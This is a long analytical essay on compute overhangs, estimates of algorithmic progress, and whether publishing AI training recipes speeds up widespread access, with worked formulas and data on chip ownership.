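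Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous recipe costs $10 billion to carry out at first and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it costs about $10 million. If three actors can afford the recipe at first, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 14%. With 100 such actors, it is over 99%. Two recipes first used on the same date could therefore pose very different risks a few years later.

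Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the years between first use and widespread use to build defences with their better models, for instance to detect cyberattacks by weaker models. Governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. This plan works badly where attack is easier than defence. For example, even an excellent protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one. The plan may also fail if nobody can control the AI, because the leaders could not then rely on their stronger models for protection. They might recognise that a system was uncontrollable and refuse to build it, but falling costs would eventually allow someone else to do so.

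The leaders could also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which extra compute adds little practical benefit. The access effect would continue, so everyone else would gradually catch up.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every actor benefits equally from better methods. Publishing a recipe helps make this true. They acknowledge that large companies can develop their own methods and keep them secret, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Secrecy can therefore delay widespread use for as long as the secret lasts, even when the hardware is already cheap, but it also concentrates power. Bostrom thinks a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical breakthrough alone than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute.

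Some dangerous recipes may need so little compute that its supply never limits their use. Pilz and colleagues note that training the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. They suggest that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Widespread use of a recipe that needs so little compute could follow almost immediately after its first use.

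### Training one system and running many

H is the wait until somebody can train the system, and doesn't measure how many copies they can then run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once for a capability that any number of copies can use. Running the copies is a variable cost, which rises with use.

There can be a shortage of compute for training and a surplus for running at the same time. The earlier example, in which the chips that trained a model could then run a million copies of it, is typical of language models, as a general formula shows. Suppose a cluster trains a model with N weights on D tokens in T seconds. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP per second. One copy of the finished model, writing r tokens per second, uses 2Nr. The number of copies that the cluster can run is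 therefore

(6ND/T) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D/(rT)

N cancels out of the formula because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to finish training in the same time.

A training bottleneck therefore does little to prevent a sudden surge in copies once somebody gets through it. There could be far fewer copies if each has to think for a long time. *GATE* notes that models can perform better when they run for longer or when several copies work in parallel. If one useful digital worker needed a thousand times as many tokens, the million workers would become a thousand. AI Impacts describes the opposite of an overhang for running, in which the first powerful AI is so expensive that it remains rare. Publishing the recipe for such an AI would be less alarming, at least until chips became cheaper.

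Secrecy can make both kinds of overhang larger. Take H = 5 and R = 9 again. If the laboratory publishes, the first user in year 5 has barely enough compute for the training run. Under secrecy, the first user arrives in year 9. If compute has continued to double every six months, by then the largest cluster is 256 times as big as the recipe requires. Its owner could finish the training in a small fraction of the time and run hundreds of times as many copies. Secrecy would have delayed the system by four years but made its arrival much more abrupt.

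Sandberg and Shulman's 2010 argument about hardware overhangs suggests the same conclusion, though it did not concern publication. Sandberg concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* that it is hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth. The argument assumes that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to its hardware, which may overstate the effect if there is soon little useful work left for extra copies.

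### Using up an overhang early

If a delay lets unused compute pile up, it might be safer to build advanced AI early, while compute is scarce. This argument became influential in February 2023, when OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of strategy under Sam Altman's name. It says that a gradual transition to a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence) is better than a sudden one. According to a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early start to make a slow takeoff more likely, partly "due to less of a compute overhang".

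OpenAI was defending early development, not the publication of recipes, and in the same statement it said it had been wrong to think it should release everything. But the argument also applies to publication. If others will find a recipe eventually, releasing it now means people learn to use it while they have fewer chips. This is one of the few arguments for publishing even when H is zero. With R = 3 and compute doubling every six months, three years of secrecy would make the overhang 64 times larger.

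The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument in more detail, though its authors do not fully accept it. They agree that a late start and a slow takeoff would be better, since that would leave more time at every stage. Their case for starting early is that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely. More laboratories may have joined the race by then, and a new computing technology or a sudden influx of money could abruptly increase the supply of compute.

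The argument also holds only if time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. During the takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments, which often act only after a danger is visible, would have something to respond to.

Christiano puts rough numbers on this trade for language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. He compared the neglected improvements to "dry tinder", because a small investment might later produce a large jump. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, since the easy improvements would already have been made. He also guessed that an extra day later on, when AI is very powerful, is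 worth about two days now. On these guesses, the trade breaks even, because the half day gained later is worth about as much as the day lost now.

Small changes to these guesses reverse the result. Christiano thinks the amount regained could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. If it is 0.9 days, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 present days, and if it is 0, the world loses the equivalent of one present day.

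He is more confident about the past. He thinks the risk today would be lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of the slower computers of the time. Developers would already have been using a large share of the world's computing hardware, so further growth would have been slower and easier to regulate. But he thought speeding up AI in 2023 was harmful on balance, because society had begun to work much harder on adapting to AI and developers were already on course to scale up very quickly.

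Christiano's argument does not transfer easily to a full training recipe. He thought it was weaker for work that makes language models more efficient than for work that improves agents. He also favoured agents because people can read and check their intermediate steps, an advantage that a recipe for a more powerful underlying model may lack. He mainly recommended sharing information about what models can do, which helps people prepare without necessarily telling them how to build anything.

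Several readers of OpenAI's statement were unconvinced. One pointed out that developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their use of compute within a few years, so if AGI arrived very soon, there would be a large overhang. Another took Altman to mean that after ten years without AGI research, chips would be so good that a small cluster could run the system. That is true of a complete halt, but AI might also take ten years because the research is difficult, with developers using new compute as it arrives. Withholding one recipe is closer to this second situation, since everyone else keeps working and building larger models. An overhang for the secret recipe would still grow, but society would meanwhile gain experience with increasingly capable systems.

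A stronger reply is that the growth of compute is not fixed in advance. One reader of the forum post on short timelines argued that chip production would be easier to slow down than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. If governments or companies could slow chip production, a delay need not create a large overhang.

OpenAI's own conduct made this objection hard to ignore. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely replied in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that even 1% of that sum would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment and would enlarge the overhang that Altman had claimed to fear. Altman retorted that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it would fail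 (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). That does not answer the objection. Christiano's reasoning supports Lovely, because Christiano thought faster progress in compute, unlike faster progress in software, would tend to speed up AI later as well.

OpenAI has since gone further into hardware. It unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). The chip is for running models, so it most directly increases the number of copies that developers can run. A company that helps determine how fast compute grows cannot justify hurrying by treating that growth as outside its control. The objection is weaker against a small laboratory or a lone researcher with a recipe, who has to take the supply of chips as given.

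The argument for starting early also depended on a small group of cautious Western companies being able to coordinate. One LessWrong reader thought OpenAI had already made this harder by releasing ChatGPT, which intensified the race. Publishing a recipe would probably do the same, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

An overhang may not make a delay more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this with a model of an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the model, each month with a system of a given capability in the world adds some risk of catastrophe. Each advance to a stronger system also adds risk, which depends on the size of the advance but not on its speed. Gan takes the combined risk at full speed, 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

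Gan then supposes that safety research achieves nothing, so a pause cannot help by giving researchers time to learn. A 12-month pause at the start still reduces the risk from 75% to about 70%. The developers spend an extra year with a weak and fairly safe system while their compute quadruples, so they later pass more quickly through the levels at which merely having the system is dangerous. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the world spends the extra year with a much more dangerous system.

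The result assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could increase the risk. People who fear an overhang believe something like this, because they expect a rapid advance to leave no time to notice and correct mistakes. If they are right, keeping a recipe secret until compute is abundant could make its eventual use more dangerous. But if Gan's assumption is closer to right, a growing overhang is a much weaker reason to publish.

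## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The wait for hardware, H in the model above, shortens as chips get cheaper and as people find ways to build the same system with fewer operations. Chip prices are fairly easy to track, but algorithmic progress is much harder to measure, and the main estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. An actor with a ten-thousandth of the compute it needs would wait more than six years at the slow rate and about two at the fast one.

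### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose that training a model to score 70% on some exam required 10^24 FLOP in 2020 and 10^23 in 2022. The requirement fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Such a fall is called "algorithmic progress", although better training data can cause it as well as better methods.

The cleanest test would be to train models of several sizes with both old and new methods. Few people can afford this with large models, so most researchers study models that companies have released. Some choose a level of capability, find the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, and draw a line through them. Others fit one equation to all the models that predicts capability from compute and release date. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results of these studies in a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, who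 co-wrote two of them.

Estimates of this rate rest on little data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and a test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. A trend line drawn through only two or three models can be absurdly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year. More plausibly, the difference arose because the two companies had been using different methods all along.

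### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is a nearly threefold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly reduction is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

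The equation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If companies with better methods also tend to buy more compute, the effects of one can be mistaken for the effects of the other. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be much lower or higher. The study is also dated, because it covers only pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

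Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include newer models, which had taken different tests from the old ones. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and put them all on one scale with the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

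The next step is to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, assuming that C = k × log(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models that differ mainly in size shows how much capability rises with compute, which gives k. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises capability by 0.5 points, and that a year later new models score 0.4 points higher with the same compute. The better methods then had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about six.

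The main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with confidence intervals that reach from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. This estimate depends heavily on k, whose value comes from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. Another way of fitting the equation gave 20-fold, and drawing lines through record-setting models gave about tenfold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. The paper measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, using models released from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then draws a line for the compute needed over time at each of a dozen capability levels. The median line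 falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, falls almost 60-fold.

The individual lines range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic objected that the result came largely from a few inefficient models, chiefly xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the compute needed for that level appears to fall sharply once a more efficient model matches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later, probably with far less compute.

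The objection was only partly right. Without those two models, the median stays at 16-fold and the weighted average falls to 44-fold. The critic accepted this but noted that newer models may also look too good because their developers train them for the tests, or because the models use more compute on each answer. The critic still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year. After weighing other evidence, MIRI estimates a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

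In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. But some simple comparisons also suggest a fast rate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both used about the same training compute. From that comparison, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two to five times a year.

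The higher figures are a poor guide to when somebody will first use a new recipe. Much of the catching up probably comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT on 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. People with a recipe for a system that nobody has built have no larger model to copy and must wait for new methods, so the estimates of three- to tenfold seem more relevant to them. Once somebody has built the system and sells access to it, others may catch up at a rate closer to MIRI's.

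### The price of using a model

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

These are the costs of running a finished model, and they can fall even if training one takes as much compute as before. A company can cut its prices because a rival did, move to cheaper chips, or find a way to serve more users at once. It can also distil a large model into a small one that costs very little to run, though it has to train the large one first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay on the subject, proposes that distillation explains most of the improvement in running efficiency. It quotes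 an estimate that this efficiency improves only about threefold a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

Someone who has only a recipe must pay for the training run before these savings matter. The 13-fold figure is more useful for estimating how many copies of the model people could run after training.

### How long an actor needs to catch up

Suppose an actor has too little compute to use a recipe, by a factor of G. Each year, algorithmic progress cuts the compute required by a factor of g, and each dollar buys h times as much compute as the year before. After t years on a constant budget, the shortfall is G/(g × h)^t. The actor catches up when this reaches 1, which takes

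t = ln(G) / ln(g × h)

If the recipe needs 10^26 FLOP and the actor can afford 10^22, then G is 10,000. With h = 1.4 and g = 3, the wait is ln(10,000)/ln(1.4 × 3), or about 6.4 years. With g = 6 and the same h, it is about 4.3 years.

| Yearly algorithmic progress (g) | Where the figure comes from | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8.9 |
| 3 | The 2024 study of 2012–2023 | 6.4 |
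| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.5 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3.0 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.1 |

The wait depends on g only through a logarithm, so it varies much less than the estimates of g do. The highest estimate in the table is 30 times the lowest, but the wait it implies is only about four times shorter. The value of h matters even less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* cites 30% a year for the growth of compute per dollar, and using 1.3 instead of 1.4 would lengthen the wait at g = 3 by about four months.

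The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner publishing a single algorithmic insight lets others reach a given capability. Suppose a laboratory discovers a technique that cuts training compute tenfold, and nobody else would have found it for a long time. Publishing it brings the capability closer for everyone by ln(10)/ln(g × h) years, which is about 19 months at g = 3 and 13 months at g = 6.

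An earlier example assumed that the cost of carrying out a dangerous recipe halves every year, so that it falls from $10 billion to $10 million in ten years. At g = 3 and h = 1.4, the same fall takes less than five years. If g is 6 and h is unchanged, it takes a little over three. If these rates apply to dangerous recipes, the period in which only a handful of actors can afford to carry one out is rather short.

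A constant budget is the formula's most pessimistic assumption about the actor. An actor that doubles its spending every year at g = 3 catches up as fast as one with a constant budget at g = 6. But the formula also overestimates the actor by assuming that it learns of every improvement. Developers keep some methods secret, and Mertens and colleagues have found that some companies are more efficient than others, so g is lower for outsiders than for the field as a whole. Withholding recipes would lower g for outsiders further.

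### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula applies one rate of progress to everybody, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a single rate exists. The researchers looked for the inventions that had produced the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and at first could account for very little of it.

In one study, researchers replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. In practice, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM,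 the leading type of language model before transformers, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

Some inventions were too difficult to test this way, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: about twofold for networks that use only some of their weights on each token, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The tested and borrowed estimates together came to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

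To explain the gap, they trained models of different sizes, the largest with 29 million weights. As compute increased, modern transformers and transformers with older components improved at the same rate, so the newer components gave a constant advantage. LSTMs improved more slowly: an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

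A little algebra shows why the gap keeps growing. Language models make some errors that no amount of training can remove. Suppose the rest of the error falls with compute C as a × C^(−p) under the old method and as b × C^(−q) under the new one. The new method then matches the old one's performance at compute C while using less compute by a factor of

gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same for everyone. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. For example, when 1 − p/q is 0.2, each thousandfold increase in compute roughly quadruples the gain.

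Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency. The "Chinchilla" finding about how to balance a network's size against its training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. Both gains are larger at larger scales. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and Chinchilla changes account for 88% of the total.

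At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress may have cut the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. On these figures, publishing the transformer helped companies with large budgets far more than anyone working with a few chips. A future recipe whose benefits also grow with scale would mostly help those who already have a lot of compute, at least at first. Keeping it from small groups would achieve little, and the main concern would be rival companies and governments reading it.

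A recipe of this kind is also hard to recognise. Its advantage may look modest or not appear at all in a small experiment, so a researcher with little compute could publish it in good faith as a minor improvement.

The result also complicates the catch-up formula. If developers train ever larger transformers without changing the design, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but it does not grow when measured against other transformers. An actor who already uses transformers and is waiting to afford a larger one therefore gains nothing from that 63%. Only new inventions and better data would make that actor's training more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* guesses that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or by about 30% a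 year. If g = 1.3 and the only other gains come from cheaper chips, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 15 years.

That is probably too slow, because small models have improved much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. None of this gain came from abandoning LSTMs, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, volunteers have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the total speedup at 33-fold over 82 steps, an average of just over 4% per step.

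Both figures measure time, and part of the gain comes from keeping the chips busier rather than from needing fewer operations. Both kinds of gain help someone short of chips. But gains from keeping chips busier end once the chips are fully used, and tricks tuned to one small model may fail on a large one.

Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's "nanochat" costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests splitting that 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. The split is a guess by someone who says they have never trained a language model, but it agrees with Epoch AI's view that data explains a large part of recent progress. A recipe describes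 how to prepare data but does not include the dataset, and companies now spend billions of dollars on their datasets. If data matters most, a reader of a published recipe benefits less than the overall rate of progress suggests.

The largest uncertainty in Gundlach's result comes from extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures assume the trend continues over another five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly secure within the range tested, but the 352-fold figure could be far from the true value.

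### Faster progress since 2024

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X at about the same time that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. These statements seem to conflict with Gundlach's picture, in which most gains came from applying two old inventions at ever larger scale.

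The two sides disagree partly because they cover different periods and count different things. Gundlach and colleagues study pretraining up to 2023. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time reasoning models appeared.

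Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Gundlach's method would treat GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as almost the same model.

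More recently, progress in pretraining itself has sped up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that its models' loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

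Extra compute alone would be a surprising explanation for a sudden acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.09 for transformers, which means that halving the removable part of the loss takes well over a thousand times as much compute. Each further cut of the same size takes more compute than the last, so steady growth in compute should produce a slowdown. Better methods or data are a more likely explanation, unless OpenAI increased its training compute enormously.

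To turn the sevenfold figure into an estimate of g, METR would need to know how much compute each model used. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. The comparison also starts from a slow period. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company made most of its progress through reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts. Still, Anthropic has sped up too. METR estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown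 calls*.

Kaplan and Gundlach can also both be right because developers need compute to find better methods. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company may spend far more on experiments than on the training run that produces a finished model, so even a modest final run can depend on an enormous stock of chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model spending on compute as also speeding up algorithmic progress. If they are right, g and h are not independent, and a shortage of chips would lengthen the wait for a recipe in two ways, by making compute scarcer and by slowing the search for methods that use less of it.

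It is unclear how much of the progress since 2023 someone with little compute could use. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training a model to reason would probably have been of little use on a model as weak as GPT-2, and became valuable only with much larger models. A recipe built on such methods may hardly work on models below a certain size. If so, small actors could benefit mainly by distilling models that larger actors had trained, which they can do only if the owners release those models or sell access to them.

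## Is there already enough compute to use a better recipe at once?

Nobody knows how much compute a recipe for general intelligence would need. There is already more than enough for a recipe that needs 10^22 FLOP, and far too little for one that needs 10^30. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Even the richest companies face a bottleneck if general intelligence needs a hundred times more than that, but there is already an overhang of compute if it needs a thousand times less.

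### The stock of chips and who controls it

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock roughly tripled that year. It also estimates that the capacity added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024. If 2026 followed that trend, the total is now around 50 million.

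According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China has about 11%, measured by electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

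The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
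| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these five used about 6.1 million chips, or 30% of those sold by then. Someone with money and a good recipe might be able to rent chips from the other 70%.

Single sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site by electrical capacity in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego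 averages about 800.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Take a recipe that needs 10^26 FLOP, a fifth as much as Grok 4. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second will not average that speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. The run therefore takes

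10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

About 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. Someone with 16 chips, which is two ordinary servers, would need about 500 years.

The leading developers could start such a run immediately. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using enough chips for 54 of these runs at once, and SpaceXAI enough for 19. Meta's Prometheus could in principle finish one in four days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for one run would cost about $140 million, which many other large companies and most governments could afford. They might still have trouble getting the chips, because the chips need to be close together on a fast network, most of the world's supply is already in use, and a cloud company would notice an order of that size.

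The same 32,000 chips could run about 350,000 copies of the finished model, each writing 20 tokens per second. This estimate assumes that the developers follow the Chinchilla finding and train on about 20 tokens per weight. By the earlier rules of thumb, the model then has about 900 billion weights, trains on about 18 trillion tokens and needs 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP to generate each token. If the chips stay at 40% utilisation, they generate about 7 million tokens per second in total.

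That utilisation is optimistic, because chips sit idle waiting for data from memory more often when generating text one token at a time than in training. At 10% utilisation, the number falls to about 90,000. Both figures are far larger than the number of researchers at any AI company.

Someone with 16 H100s could never train this model from the recipe, but could run it if they had the weights. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 900 GB, and the chips have 1,280 GB of memory. By the same arithmetic, the chips could run up to 175 copies, though probably considerably fewer because the weights leave so little memory free.

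In an intermediate case, the missing insight is a way to improve a finished model, which readers could apply to open weights they had already downloaded. If the improvement took 1% of the original training compute, they would need 320 chips for 90 days, or about $1.4 million at the same price. Many universities and start-ups could pay that. A laboratory that had used 10^26 FLOP to train its own model might easily assume, wrongly, that its readers would need as much.

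### Large training runs or a brain-like method

People who expect general intelligence to come from language models mostly expect it to take very large training runs, and the big AI companies are spending as if they agree. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a recipe needed 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, compute would be a real bottleneck, but at fivefold growth it would last only a little under three years, or less if algorithmic progress cut the requirement.

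Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thinks somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, and that it will need remarkably little hardware. Byrnes is a safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, and he wrote the sceptical essay on algorithmic progress discussed earlier. He doubts that language models will ever manage some things people can do, such as founding a company and building it into a billion-dollar business with no outside help.

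His main evidence is the existence of the human brain. Only about 25,000 genes specify the whole body, including the brain, so the brain's learning method cannot be enormously complicated. Evolution also had little time to change that method after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, though their brains had not evolved for any of these.

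The argument is a good reason to think such a method is possible, but a much weaker reason to expect anyone to find it soon, since researchers have studied the cortex for decades without working out how it learns. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become feasible. Language models have also kept improving, and improved faster after 2024, which makes it less obvious that anyone needs a different method.

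The two positions may differ less than they seem to. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how new an approach general intelligence would require. He argues that it will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning. If the new approach adds one more step to today's language models, the recipe might need as much compute as they do, or it might work on models people already have.

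### Estimates from the brain

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimates a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, so the range for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes argues for at most 10^14 signals per second at one FLOP each, or 10^14 FLOP per second. An RTX 4090 can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

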